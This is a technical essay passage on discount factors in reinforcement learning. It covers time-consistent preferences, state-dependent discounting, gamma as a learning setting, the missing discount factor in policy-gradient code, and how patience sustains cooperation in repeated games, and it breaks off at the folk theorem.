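Over time, the agent may scale all its weights by the same factor, but their ratios must stay the same. Scaling is harmless because it multiplies the return of every policy by the same number. A changed ratio can reverse the agent's preferences. Suppose that at step 1 a reward at step 10 counts twice as much as one at step 11, but that at step 10 it counts three times as much. The agent will have a choice at step 10 between a reward of 1 immediately and a reward of 2.5 one step later. At step 1 it plans to wait, because a reward of 1 at step 10 is worth the same as 2 at step 11. When step 10 arrives, the immediate reward is worth the same as 3 at step 11, so the agent takes it instead. Any change in a ratio causes a reversal like this for some pair of rewards, because the ratio between two rewards can always fall between the old and new values.

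To get exponential discounting, we also need to assume that the weight depends only on the delay, so that w(k, t) = v(t−k) for some function v. For the weights at steps 1 and 2, the theorem then gives v(t−2) = α₂ v(t−1) for every t ≥ 2, so each extra step of delay divides the weight by α₂. This gives exponential discounting, v(n) = v(0)γⁿ, with γ = 1/α₂.

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, had already reached this result for a consumer who spreads a fixed stock of goods over time. The consumer will keep to a plan made in 1956 only if the importance of 1957 relative to 1958 is the same in 1957 as it was in 1956. Strotz worked in continuous time, where the best plan depends on the percentage rate at which the weight on a date falls at each delay. A date's delay shrinks as the date approaches, so the consumer will keep to the plan only if that rate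 is the same at every delay, which Strotz called "the harmony case".

### An agent that postpones forever

Lattimore and Hutter give an example of how badly an inconsistent agent can do. At each step the agent can either wait, which gives no reward, or stop, which gives a single reward and nothing afterward. The reward for stopping is 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3 and so on. At each step, the agent counts only the total reward from that step and the next.

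At step 1, stopping gives a reward of 1/2 and stopping one step later gives 2/3, so the agent waits and plans to stop at step 2. At step 2, the reward of 3/4 for stopping at step 3 is within its horizon, so it waits again. The same thing happens at every later step. The agent never stops and receives no reward, even though waiting was the best choice at each step under the weights it had then.

An agent that discounts at γ = 0.9 does stop. Seen from step 1, stopping at step t is worth 0.9^(t−1) × t/(t+1). This value is 0.5, 0.6, 0.608 and 0.583 for the first four steps and then keeps falling, so the agent plans to stop at step 3. At step 3, it compares 0.75 now with 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 a step later, and stops as planned. With γ = 0.999, it would wait until step 31 and collect 31/32.

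Programs that play zero-sum games often use a sliding window, because they search a fixed number of moves ahead from the current position. Lattimore and Hutter note that this seems to cause serious problems only rarely in practice, presumably because players in most strategic games can't keep gaining a little more by waiting.

They also prove that nearly consistent weights do little harm. The agent's loss, measured by its weights at step 1, is limited by how much the weights change from step to step. For example, an agent with γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1 might replan at every step and look only 100 steps ahead. It is technically inconsistent, but by this bound it loses less than 0.001 out of a possible 10. Rounding errors in γ are harmless for the same reason.

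### Weights tied to dates

If we drop the premise that only delay matters, an agent can have consistent preferences with almost any sequence of weights, as long as it assigns each weight to a date and doesn't change it later. Suppose an agent counts every reward up to step 10 equally and ignores later rewards. In the waiting problem, it plans to stop at step 10, does so, and collects 10/11. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) gives its agents a fixed lifetime for this reason. A sliding window also covers a finite number of steps, but its end moves forward with every step the agent takes.

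Even hyperbolic weights are consistent over time if the agent measures delay from a fixed date. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, suggest that an agent that settled its preferences m steps ago could weight a reward t steps away by 1/(1+t+m). The usual weight, 1/(1+t), produces preference reversals because it measures delay from the current step.

Date-based weights can also make an agent more patient over time. If the reward at step t has weight 1/t², an agent at step k has an effective horizon of roughly k steps. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) describes a consistent discount function with a growing horizon as an effective way to discount. Theorists can also work with date-based weights. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) uses a more general Bellman equation to extend its results to time-consistent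 weights that fall faster than exponential ones.

The drawback is that the agent must keep track of time, because its best action may depend on how much of its lifetime remains. A stationary policy is therefore no longer always good enough. In an experiment in *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026), a method with a time-dependent policy outperformed an earlier, time-inconsistent method and reached high returns faster.

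Whether it is reasonable to assume that only delay matters depends on the task. Strotz gives the example of champagne on 26 September. The weight the drinker gives it may depend on how far away the day is, or on the day being the drinker's birthday, in which case the weight need not change as the day approaches. A warehouse robot with no closing date has little reason to treat one day differently from another, but a football player has a reason to treat the last minute differently.

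Halevy (2015) separates three properties that are easy to confuse:

- *Time consistency*: the agent ranks the same dated rewards in the same way at every step.
- *Time invariance*: the agent's ranking of rewards by their delays stays the same as the calendar advances.
- *Stationarity*: at any one moment, adding the same delay to two rewards leaves their ranking unchanged.

Any two of these imply the third. The agent with a ten-step lifetime satisfies only the first. At step 1 it prefers a reward of 6 at step 10 to a reward of 5 at step 9, but if both arrive a step later it prefers the 5, because the 6 would then arrive after its lifetime ends. Millner and Heal (2018) point out that some economists have used "time consistency" to mean invariance and stationarity combined, which is a stronger requirement.

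### Consistency does not determine γ

An agent with γ = 0.5 is as consistent as one with γ = 0.999, although their effective horizons are 2 and 1,000 steps. An agent that weights all rewards equally (γ = 1) is also consistent, though its total reward may be infinite.

Sometimes a fact about the world, such as an interest rate, determines γ. Miller and Yampolskiy consider an agent that can borrow and lend freely at a fixed rate. If the rate is 5 per cent per step, a payment of 1.05 one step from now is worth exactly 1 now, so γ for money is 1/1.05, or about 0.952. Economists usually treat γ as a fact about a person's preferences, as Rawat describes, but a robot has no such preferences until a designer supplies them.

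### What Koopmans assumed

Economists often justify exponential discounting with axioms, which are conditions that any reasonable preferences should supposedly meet. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, showed that a few simple conditions on preferences between infinite programmes of consumption imply impatience, at least for broad classes of programmes. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans’ constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, later repaired technical problems in the argument and restated its two main conditions:

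- *Stationarity*: if two programmes start with the same item, dropping it and moving everything else one step earlier does not change which programme the agent prefers.
- *Independence*: the agent's preference about what to have in the first two steps does not depend on what comes afterwards.

Bleichrodt and colleagues add some technical conditions, including one that makes the very remote future nearly irrelevant. They prove that all these conditions hold exactly when the agent ranks programmes by a discounted sum with a single factor between 0 and 1.

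The two main conditions, stationarity and independence, are substantive assumptions about what the agent wants. An agent with a deadline violates stationarity, which Bleichrodt and colleagues call the most critical empirical condition in the model. Lattimore and Hutter give an example of a diner who violates independence. The diner prefers pizza to pasta but dislikes eating the same dish twice in a row. If the third evening's meal is pizza, the diner would rather have pizza and then pasta on the first two evenings. If the third meal is pasta, the diner may prefer pasta and then pizza, because that order avoids a repeat.

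The standard way to handle the diner's case in reinforcement learning is to include the previous meal in the state and let the reward depend on it, so that an ordinary sum of rewards can express the dislike of repeats. Adding the time to the state handles deadlines in a similar way. Both changes enlarge the state, which gives the agent more to learn.

### Discounts that vary with state and action

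Koopmans studied programmes whose contents are certain. In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) asks what kind of discounting rational preferences imply when an agent's actions have uncertain results. The agent's preferences are between "prospects", each a starting state together with a policy to follow from it.

Pitis uses seven axioms. Four are standard in expected utility theory and ensure that the agent ranks gambles by the expected value of some utility function. The fifth requires the agent to be indifferent to actions it would never have the chance to take. The sixth, dynamic consistency, requires the agent to rank plans for later the same way just before an action as just after it. The seventh requires that, as n grows, the value of following a policy for n steps and then switching to another approaches the value of following the first policy forever.

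The discount comes from the sixth axiom. Fix a state s and an action a. The agent has one utility function for plans as they look before the action and another for plans as they look afterwards. By dynamic consistency the two functions rank all plans, and all gambles over plans, in the same way. Expected utility theory says that two such functions can differ only by an added constant and a positive multiplier. Calling the constant R(s, a) and the multiplier Γ(s, a), we get

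U(s, a, then plan Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × E[ U(s′, Π) ].

This looks like the usual relation between a value now and a value one step later, except that the discount Γ can vary with the state and action. The axioms don't require it to be constant.

Pitis illustrates this with an agent that walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths: high, middle and low. It can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. The table shows the utilities Pitis assigns to seven routes and the values those routes get when a designer tries to reproduce the utilities with γ = 0.9.

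| Route | Assigned utility | Value with constant γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay low forever | 100 | 100 |
| Start in the middle, jump down at once | 80 | 80 |
| Start in the middle, walk one step, then jump | 70 | 70 |
| Start high, jump down twice at once | 70 | 70 |
| Start high, walk one step, then jump down twice | 60 | 60 |
| Stay in the middle forever | 0 | −20 |
| Stay high forever | 50 | −30 |

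The top five rows determine the rewards. Walking one step in the middle and then jumping is worth 70, and jumping at once is worth 80, so the reward for a step in the middle must be 70 − 80γ. By the same reasoning, the reward for a step on the high path must be 60 − 70γ. The middle reward is larger by 10 − 10γ, which is positive for every γ below 1. For any such γ, staying in the middle forever must therefore be worth more than staying high forever, which is the opposite of the assigned order.

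Variable discounts can reproduce all seven utilities. In one solution from Pitis, each step on the high path has a reward of 25 and a discount of 0.5, and each step in the middle has a reward of 0 and a discount of 0.875. Lattimore and Hutter's theorem does not rule this agent out, because it covers weights that depend only on time, and the weights here also depend on where the agent walks.

The discount can even exceed 1 in places. Suppose that an agent walking on the high path trips half the time and slides to the middle, and that a high step has a discount of 1.2. If the agent tries to stay high and jumps down from the middle once it has tripped, its utility U satisfies

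U = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5 × U + 0.5 × 80),

which gives 182.5. The result is finite because the agent has only a one-in-two chance of staying high at each step, so U appears on the right with a multiplier of just 0.6. Earlier theorists had limited the discount to 1 by requiring a bounded utility for every imaginable sequence of states and actions. Pitis objects that a chess program has no need to evaluate an impossible sequence of moves.

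*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) starts from a different set of five axioms. It does keep the discount between 0 and 1, but here too the discount can vary from one transition to another.

### What a defender of constant γ can reply

Pitis also proves a result that favours constant discounting. For any γ from 0 up to but not including 1, there is exactly one reward function that makes the agent's truly best policy optimal and gives the right value to each action followed by the best policy. Writing U* for the utility of doing as well as possible, that function is

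R(s, a) = U*(s, a) − γ E[ U*(s′) ].

Pitis calls the result the "optimizing MDP" (Markov decision process). The right-hand column of the cliff table is based on this model. An agent with those rewards correctly jumps down to the low path, and misjudges only the two routes that no sensible agent would take. A defender of constant γ can therefore say that it rules out no optimal behaviour, as long as the designer is free to choose the rewards.

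This is a good reply for a single agent that can find its best policy. But the designer must know U* to use the formula, which requires solving the problem first. Pitis also warns that an agent may never find the best policy, in which case its ranking of the other policies matters.

The reply is weaker in games, because U* depends on how the other agents behave. Suppose another agent blocks the way from the middle path to the low one. With Pitis's variable discounts, an agent on the high path should now stay there, for a utility of 50. An agent using the rewards built for γ = 0.9 values staying high at −30 and jumping down and remaining in the middle at −20, so it jumps and gets a true utility of −2. The designer could compute new rewards for the blocked cliff, but would have to do so again whenever the other agents changed their policies.

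A constant γ may still be a sensible default when the designer has no particular reason to make the discount depend on the date or state, because it is simple. It has one parameter and doesn't require keeping track of time. Time consistency is not a further reason to choose it, since Pitis's agents are also consistent.

### Credible plans in games

Time consistency is a property of how one agent ranks streams of rewards. In a game, an agent may also want others to believe that it will follow its plan, and consistent preferences are not enough to make the plan credible.

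Suppose a firm, the incumbent, has a market to itself. A second firm decides once whether to enter. If it enters, the incumbent makes a single, irreversible choice between sharing the market and fighting a price war.

| Outcome | Incumbent's reward per step | Entrant's reward per step | Incumbent's return at γ = 0.9 | Entrant's return at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second firm stays out | 4 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
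| It enters, incumbent shares | 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| It enters, incumbent fights | −1 | −1 | −10 | −10 |

Before the second firm decides, the incumbent would like to commit to fighting. If the second firm believed the commitment, it would stay out, and the incumbent would earn 40. But after entry, sharing earns the incumbent 20 and fighting earns it −10, so it shares. For a general γ, sharing earns 2/(1−γ) and fighting earns −1/(1−γ), so the incumbent shares however patient it is. The second firm can work this out, so it enters.

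The incumbent always prefers having the market to itself over sharing it, and sharing it over fighting. Before entry, a plan to fight would keep the other firm out if that firm believed it, but after entry, carrying out the plan would only start a price war. A single agent in a fixed environment doesn't have this problem, because the environment responds only to its actions, not its plans. Lattimore and Hutter prove that if such an agent's weights are time-consistent, it can't gain by later deviating from the policy that was best at the start.

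"Stay out" and "fight any entrant" together form a Nash equilibrium. The second firm avoids a loss, and the incumbent loses nothing by threatening to fight because the second firm never enters. To exclude empty threats like this one, game theorists use subgame perfection, which requires the policies to form an equilibrium from every situation that could arise, including those that don't arise when everyone follows the policies. We can find the subgame-perfect equilibrium of this game by working backwards. The incumbent would respond to entry by sharing, so the second firm enters.

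A stationary equilibrium of a discounted game also excludes the empty threat if it holds from every starting state and "the second firm has entered" is one of those states. Learning agents may not find such an equilibrium, though. If the second firm happens to stay out during training, the incumbent never experiences the cost of fighting, so nothing corrects its policy.

In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) found the same problem in economic policy. One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. If people knew the government would never pay for dams, they would stay away. But once the houses are there, protecting them is the better choice. People foresee this and build, and the government then builds the dams. The government has a fixed objective that everybody agrees on. Kydland and Prescott stress that short-sightedness is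 not the cause either, since the government takes the whole future into account. But when it chooses the best action at each moment, it ignores that people made their earlier decisions by predicting that choice.

Economists also call this "time inconsistency", so it is easily confused with Strotz's problem. Strotz's consumer changes its mind about what it wants, while Kydland and Prescott's government wants the same thing throughout but finds that its best plan is no longer worth carrying out. Exponential discounting solves the consumer's problem but not the government's. The government needs a way to bind itself, such as a law against building on the flood plain, and the incumbent would need something similar, such as a contract it cannot break.

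## The discount factor as a setting of the learning algorithm

Many designers train agents with γ below 1 even though they want to maximize the plain sum of rewards, which is also what they report. For example, they may want a robot to walk as far as it can in an episode (one run of a task from start to finish), or a team to collect as many items as possible. They discount during training because it makes learning steadier. Dewanto and Gallagher call such a discount factor "artificial" because it belongs to the solution method rather than to the task, as an interest rate or a chance of stopping would. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that this distinction has blurred in practice. Ideally γ would come from the task, but agents that use neural networks generally learn more stably with a lower γ, even if the objective includes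 no discounting.

If γ is only a setting of the learning algorithm, like the step size, the designer can try several values and keep whichever gives the highest undiscounted score. Changing γ would change the problem if γ described what the agent values.

### Steadier estimates from a shorter horizon

Random events later in an episode make it harder for a learning agent to tell which of its actions helped. Suppose an action raises the current reward by 1, and every reward contains independent noise with a variance of 1. The variance of the discounted return is then 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …, or 1/(1−γ²). This is about 5 at γ = 0.9 and 50 at γ = 0.99, while an undiscounted sum over 1,000 steps has a variance of 1,000. The number of runs needed to detect the action's effect is proportional to the variance, so the undiscounted learner needs about 20 times as many runs as one with γ = 0.99. With several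 agents, the random choices of the others add to the noise.

Discounting also limits the error that builds up from bootstrapping, which means learning from one's own estimates, as Q-learning does. An error in the estimate for the next state shrinks by a factor of γ each time it passes back another step. If every update also adds a new error of up to ε, the total can reach ε + γε + γ²ε + …, or ε/(1−γ). This is 10ε at γ = 0.9 and 100ε at γ = 0.99, but at γ = 1 the total can grow without limit. Multi-agent learning keeps producing new errors because estimates go out of date whenever another agent changes its policy.

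Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020), in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, tested whether lower variance explains the whole benefit. They trained simulated robots with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a popular algorithm in which an "actor" learns to choose actions and a "critic" learns to estimate values. Each episode lasted at most 1,000 steps, and they measured the undiscounted total reward. They tried discount factors of 0.95, 0.97, 0.99, 0.995 and 1 for the critic. The best was always below 1, and using 1 usually hurt performance.

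They then switched the critic to one-step bootstrapping, which exposes it to less randomness than adding up all the later rewards, but a γ below 1 still did better. They also gave the critic extra samples from each state, which should help by averaging out noise. The extra samples had roughly the expected effect at γ = 0.99, but at γ = 1 they made performance significantly worse in four of six tasks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that long-horizon values are harder for a neural network to represent, so its estimates for states outside its training data get worse.

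### Discounting when data are scarce

An agent with little data can mistake a lucky run for a good policy. Statisticians often reduce this kind of error by regularisation, which adds a penalty that keeps estimates from becoming extreme. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) showed that lowering γ has the same effect as adding such a penalty. The paper cites earlier work that recommended planning with a lower γ. Marek Petrik and Bruno Scherrer (2009) recommended it when value estimates are inaccurate, and Nan Jiang and colleagues (2015) when an agent plans with a model built from few data.

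The proof takes a few lines of algebra. Suppose the task's true discount factor is γₑ but the agent learns with a smaller γ. After seeing a reward r and a next state s′, it changes its estimate V(s) in proportion to

r + γV(s′) − V(s).

Multiplying this by γₑ/γ, which a smaller learning rate can offset, gives

(γₑ/γ)r + γₑV(s′) − V(s) − ((γₑ−γ)/γ)V(s).

The first three terms are the ordinary update for γₑ, with slightly larger rewards. The last term pulls V(s) towards zero, exactly as a penalty of λV(s)² would, with λ = (γₑ−γ)/(2γ). So learning with γ = 0.9 when the true discount factor is 0.99 is the same as learning with 0.99, with rewards 10 per cent larger and a penalty of 0.05V(s)².

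Amit and colleagues tested the effect of lowering γ on 1,000 randomly generated four-by-four grids with a true γ of 0.99. When data were scarce, a lower γ gave noticeably more accurate value estimates. They also trained simulated robots for at most 200,000 steps and measured their undiscounted scores. A γ around 0.99 worked best with the full training, and a lower γ generally did better with fewer steps.

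However, lowering γ is a crude way to regularise. The penalty applies each time the agent visits a state, so it is weakest in rarely visited states, where the estimates are likely to be worst. In the grid experiments, the benefit was smaller when the data covered the states unevenly. A standard penalty on the size of the parameters helped about as much there, without changing the horizon.

### The bias against delayed rewards

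With a low γ, the agent may very reliably learn the wrong policy. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) gives an example with two paths. The left path gives a reward of 10 immediately. The right path gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50, so its discounted return is 50γ − 50γ². Without discounting, the left path is better, by 10 to 0. But an agent with γ = 0.5 values the right path at 12.5 and takes it, because it gives too little weight to the loss at the end.

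The agent prefers the right path for any γ between about 0.28 and 0.72. Below that range it goes left again, but only because it gives little weight to the 50 as well. Moving γ closer to 1 can therefore make the policy worse before it makes it better. Dewanto and Gallagher note that for a single agent with finitely many states and actions, there is always a threshold above which raising γ no longer changes the best policy. Here it is about 0.72. In a real task the designer rarely knows the threshold, and setting γ far above it to be safe slows learning.

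Samiei and colleagues also measured how the best discount factor depends on the task. A single agent, which kept a table of values, had to collect 40 rewards of 1 each in two clusters on opposite sides of a grid. They compared γ = 1 with nine discount factors from 0.5 to 0.998, each with about twice the effective horizon of the one before. When the rewards were tightly clustered (a standard deviation of 1 to 5 cells), the best γ was 0.938, an effective horizon of 16 steps. When they were more dispersed (6 to 10 cells), it was 0.969, or 32 steps. These are neighbouring values among the ten tested, so the experiment gives only a rough estimate of the change. Reducing the number of rewards per cluster also favoured a higher γ.

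The best horizon varied more between different kinds of task:

| Task | Best effective horizon |
|---|---|
| Collect 40 rewards within 5,000 steps | 16 to 32 steps |
| Reach a goal worth 40 within 2,500 steps, avoiding lava | 32 to 512 steps |
| Collect a prize worth 36 before it disappears, then eight small rewards | 128 steps |

The main measure was the undiscounted total, so γ was only a setting of the learning algorithm. In the first task, the best horizon was less than a hundredth of the time limit.

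To avoid choosing γ by hand, Samiei and colleagues trained a separate value table for each discount factor and a small network that sets each table's weight in each state. (Fixed mixtures of this kind can also reproduce hyperbolic discounting.) The agent faced the three tasks in turn, for 4,000 episodes each, and scored between 36 and 40 out of 40. In the third task it always learned to get the large prize, but it collected the small rewards less consistently, and in five runs the network gave more weight to poor discount factors.

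The method's designers still had to reset the learning and exploration rates at every change of task and pick a different starting learning rate for each task. They did not compare the method with other ways of adapting γ, or test it with neural-network value estimates or with several agents.

### The missing factor in policy-gradient code

PPO belongs to a family of algorithms called policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that raises the return fastest. For the discounted return, that direction is

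E[ Σ γᵗ ψ(sₜ, aₜ) Q(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where the sum runs over the steps of an episode, Q is the discounted value of the action, and ψ is the direction that makes the action more likely. Discounting enters twice. Inside Q, it reduces the weight of rewards that come long after the action. The outer factor γᵗ reduces the weight of the decision itself, because everything that follows from a decision at step t is at least t steps away from the start.

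Most code leaves out the outer factor. This is practical, since at γ = 0.99 the factor would give a decision at step 500 a weight of only 0.007, and the agent would learn almost nothing from it. But the resulting update is not the gradient of the discounted return, which needs both factors, or of the undiscounted return, which needs neither. Nota and Thomas (2019) proved in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* that the update is not, in general, the gradient of any function.

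Their proof uses a task with two decisions. The agent first continues with probability p or quits. If it continues, it collects a reward of 1 with probability q or leaves with nothing. Each probability has its own parameter. Writing p′ and q′ for the rates at which p and q rise with their parameters, we get

| Update | First parameter | Second parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the undiscounted return, pq | p′q | pq′ |
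| Gradient of the discounted return, γpq | γp′q | γpq′ |
| Common code | γp′q | pq′ |

The last row is not the gradient of any smooth function when γ is below 1. In such a gradient, the first entry changes with the second parameter at the same rate as the second entry changes with the first, but here those rates are γp′q′ and p′q′.

The error is harmless in this task because all three updates raise both probabilities. In another example from Nota and Thomas, the error leads to the worst possible policy. The agent chooses between A and B twice, and a final reward depends on the second choice.

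| Reward | Always A | Always B |
|---|---|---|
| After the first decision | 1 | −1 |
| After the second decision | −2 | 2 |
| At the end | 100 | −100 |

A single parameter sets the probability of A in every state, and γ is 0, so Q contains only the immediate reward. This reward is 2 higher for A at the first decision and 4 higher for B at the second. With the outer factor, the second decision would have no weight and the agent would learn to choose A. It would also learn to choose A if there were no discounting. The common update gives both decisions equal weight, so the agent learns to choose B, which is the worst choice under both the discounted and undiscounted objectives. Nota and Thomas chose γ = 0 for simplicity, and say that similar examples exist for γ of 0.99 or higher if episodes are long. Agents share parameters between states in this way whenever they use a neural network or cannot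 see the full state, and both are common in multi-agent systems.

Nota and Thomas also reviewed the eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular software library, including PPO. All eight left out the outer factor, and only one of the original papers mentioned this. An October 2026 revision clarifies that the proof covers the plain update, summed over episodes that the current policy generates. The proof doesn't automatically apply to complete algorithms such as PPO, which modify the update in other ways.

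Later work partly explains why these algorithms still do well. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the common update as a biased approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted return, because practitioners usually care about that return. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch*, prove that the exact version of the common update still reaches the best discounted return if every state has its own action probabilities and an episode can start in any state. Then the missing factor changes only how quickly the policy improves in each state. This result doesn't cover the harmful example above, which depends on states sharing a parameter.

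For policies with shared parameters, Wang and colleagues prove a limit on how far the commonly used update can be from the correct one, after rescaling both. In episodic tasks, this limit is proportional to 1−γ, so raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes it ten times smaller. The limit also grows with the square of a bound on the expected episode length, so it does not rule out large differences at high γ when episodes are long. These results are for one agent in a fixed environment.

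Restoring the missing factor does not always help. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary PPO can beat a corrected version even when the goal is the discounted return, and they attribute this to the network learning useful features from late steps. The corrected version did better when they changed the tasks so that rewards switched sign partway through an episode, which made late experience misleading.

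### Rewards that arrive only at the end

In some multi-agent tasks, each agent receives a reward of 1 at the end of the episode if it has met its goal, such as reaching a target without colliding, and 0 otherwise. The designer then wants to maximise the probability of success. In *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) work out when discounting interferes with this.

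If every episode lasts exactly H steps, discounting doesn't change the ranking of strategies, because the expected return is the probability of success times γᴴ, which is the same for every strategy. The Nash equilibria also stay the same, although every gain from deviating is scaled down by γᴴ.

However, many environments end the episode as soon as the agent succeeds or fails. A success at step T is then worth γᵀ, so discounting also favours speed. Suppose one strategy succeeds 90 per cent of the time, always at step 100, and another succeeds 60 per cent of the time, always at step 20. With γ = 0.99, the first is worth 0.9 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.33 and the second 0.6 × 0.99²⁰ = 0.49, so the agent learns the less reliable strategy.

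A high enough γ prevents this. If no episode lasts more than H steps, the discounted return is at least γᴴ times the probability of success and never more than that probability. To keep the difference below a chosen error ξ for every strategy, it is enough to have

γ ≥ (1−ξ)^(1/H).

Keeping the error to at most 0.05 in episodes of up to 100 steps requires a γ of at least 0.95^(0.01), or about 0.9995. This gives an effective horizon of nearly 2,000 steps, about 20 times the longest episode. The two strategies above then have values of 0.86 and 0.59, which ranks them correctly. The error bound also means that if no agent can gain by deviating under the discounted reward, none can raise its probability of success by more than 0.05 by deviating. Setting γ = 1 removes the bias, and the return stays finite because the episodes end.

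The same arithmetic applies to a language-model agent that receives one reward for a correct answer. If each token (a word or part of a word) counts as a step and γ is 0.99, a correct answer of 500 tokens is worth about 150 times as much as one of 1,000 tokens. A designer who doesn't want such strong pressure towards short answers needs a γ very close to 1, or no discounting.

### Choosing γ for a team

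Adalat and colleagues used γ values of 0.99 and 1 in experiments on eight games with two or more agents, including pursuit, harvesting and a repeated stag hunt. Their bound guarantees an error below 0.05 at γ = 0.99 only if episodes last five steps or fewer. Amit and colleagues describe 0.99 as the common choice for simulated robots. A designer can also change γ during training. Amit and colleagues cite OpenAI Five, a team of agents that played the video game Dota 2, whose designers raised γ as learning progressed so that the agents would learn short-term behaviour first.

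Members of the same team can also have different discount factors. *DSDF* (Perepu and Dey, 2021) proposes this for teams in which some robots have become unreliable through wear and no longer always carry out the actions their policy selects. The method gives less reliable agents a lower γ, so that they take on short, immediate tasks and leave long-term plans to the others. A neural network, trained alongside the agents, sets each agent's γ from the agents' observations and the state of the environment. A simpler version starts every agent at γ = 1 and lowers an agent's γ slightly each time its action differs from the one its policy selected.

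Random actions make returns noisy and hard to estimate, which is the same variance argument for a lower γ as before. A weaker but plausible argument is that mistakes add up. An agent that acts at random 60 per cent of the time follows its policy for five steps in a row only about 1 per cent of the time. But this unreliability does not make later rewards less valuable to the team, and a correct estimate of expected return would already account for the random actions.

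Perepu and Dey tested the method on one modified foraging game. Six agents gathered food on a 30-by-30 grid, each with its own target amount. Three were reliable, and the other three acted at random 20, 40 and 60 per cent of the time. The network learned discount factors of at least 0.9 for the reliable agents, lower ones for the rest, and the lowest for the noisiest agents. The team earned a higher average reward than teams trained with independent Q-learning or with QMIX, which combines the agents' values into a team value, whether or not there was enough food for every agent to reach its target.

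This is weak evidence for varying γ within a team. The comparison did not include QMIX with a lower γ for all six agents, so part of the gain could come from discounting more heavily, whether or not γ varies between agents. The method also assumes that each agent is as unreliable in use as it was in training. A robot that continued to wear out would need a new discount factor, and its teammates might have to relearn their policies.

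## How patience affects cooperation between agents

When several agents can respond to one another's past actions, changing γ can turn a joint policy into an equilibrium or stop it from being one. An agent that cooperates today gives up an immediate gain for better treatment later, and γ determines how much the later treatment counts. γ is therefore part of the task. If it were only a setting of the learning algorithm, changing it might help or hinder learning but would leave the task the same.

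In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma described earlier (3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, 5 for a lone defector and 0 for the other agent), mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Repeating the game forever adds cooperative equilibria, but only if the agents are patient enough.

### How much patience cooperation needs

Suppose each agent cooperates until somebody defects, and then defects forever. This policy is called grim trigger. If both agents keep cooperating, each has a return of 3/(1−γ). An agent that defects gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, for a return of 5 + γ/(1−γ). Cooperating is at least as good if

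3/(1−γ) ≥ 5 + γ/(1−γ).

Multiplying both sides by 1−γ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4γ, so the condition is

γ ≥ (5−3)/(5−1) = 1/2.

At γ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting is worth 14. At γ = 0.4, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting is worth 5.67, so cooperation breaks down. If γ is the probability that the game continues, cooperation requires at least a 50% chance of another round. Both agents need a γ of at least 0.5, so one impatient agent is enough to prevent cooperation.

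More patient agents can sustain cooperation with a punishment less harsh than permanent defection. Suppose a defection leads to n rounds of mutual defection, after which both agents cooperate again. A defecting agent gains 2 immediately and loses 2 in each round of punishment, so cooperation is stable if γ + γ² + … + γⁿ is at least 1.

| Response to a defection | Smallest γ that sustains cooperation |
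|---|---|
| One round of mutual defection | none below 1 |
| Two rounds | 0.618 |
| Three rounds | 0.544 |
| Five rounds | 0.509 |
| Permanent defection | 0.5 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.667 |

Tit-for-tat, which won both of Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments in the early 1980s, cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. An agent that defects once against it and then goes back to cooperating gets 5 and then 0, instead of 3 and 3. The agent gains 2 now and loses 3 one round later, so it has no reason to defect this way if 3γ ≥ 2, or γ ≥ 2/3. Deterring permanent defection only requires γ ≥ 1/2, because the punishment is the same as under grim trigger.

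Two tit-for-tat agents also handle mistakes badly. After a single accidental defection they take turns defecting, and their payoffs alternate between 5 and 0. At γ = 0.9, the agent that suffered the first defection gets 26.3 by retaliating, as tit-for-tat requires, but would get 30 by overlooking it. The threat to retaliate is therefore not credible, so the pair of policies, though a Nash equilibrium, is not subgame perfect. The other punishments in the table don't have this problem, because defecting is the best reply to a partner that will defect anyway.

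### Why punishment needs memory

The repeated prisoner's dilemma has only one state, so a stationary policy is a fixed probability of cooperating. An agent with such a policy can't punish its partner for defecting, because it behaves the same way whatever its partner did. If the partner cooperates with probability q in every round, defecting earns 1 + q more per round than cooperating and doesn't reduce later rewards. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium in stationary policies, even at γ = 0.999.

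The designer can make punishment possible by including the last joint action in the state. The agents can then distinguish four situations, one for each combination of moves, and grim trigger becomes a stationary policy that cooperates only after mutual cooperation. The rewards and γ stay the same, but the set of stationary equilibria is larger.

This memory makes learning harder, because the number of situations grows quickly with the number of agents and actions. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated firms that chose among 15 prices and remembered every firm's last price. Each firm had to estimate 3,375 action values when there were two firms, about 50,000 when there were three, and over 750,000 when there were four.

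### The folk theorem

Cooperation is only one of many outcomes that patient agents can sustain. The general result is known as the folk theorem, and the best-known version for discounted games is by Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. It concerns average payoffs per round that are

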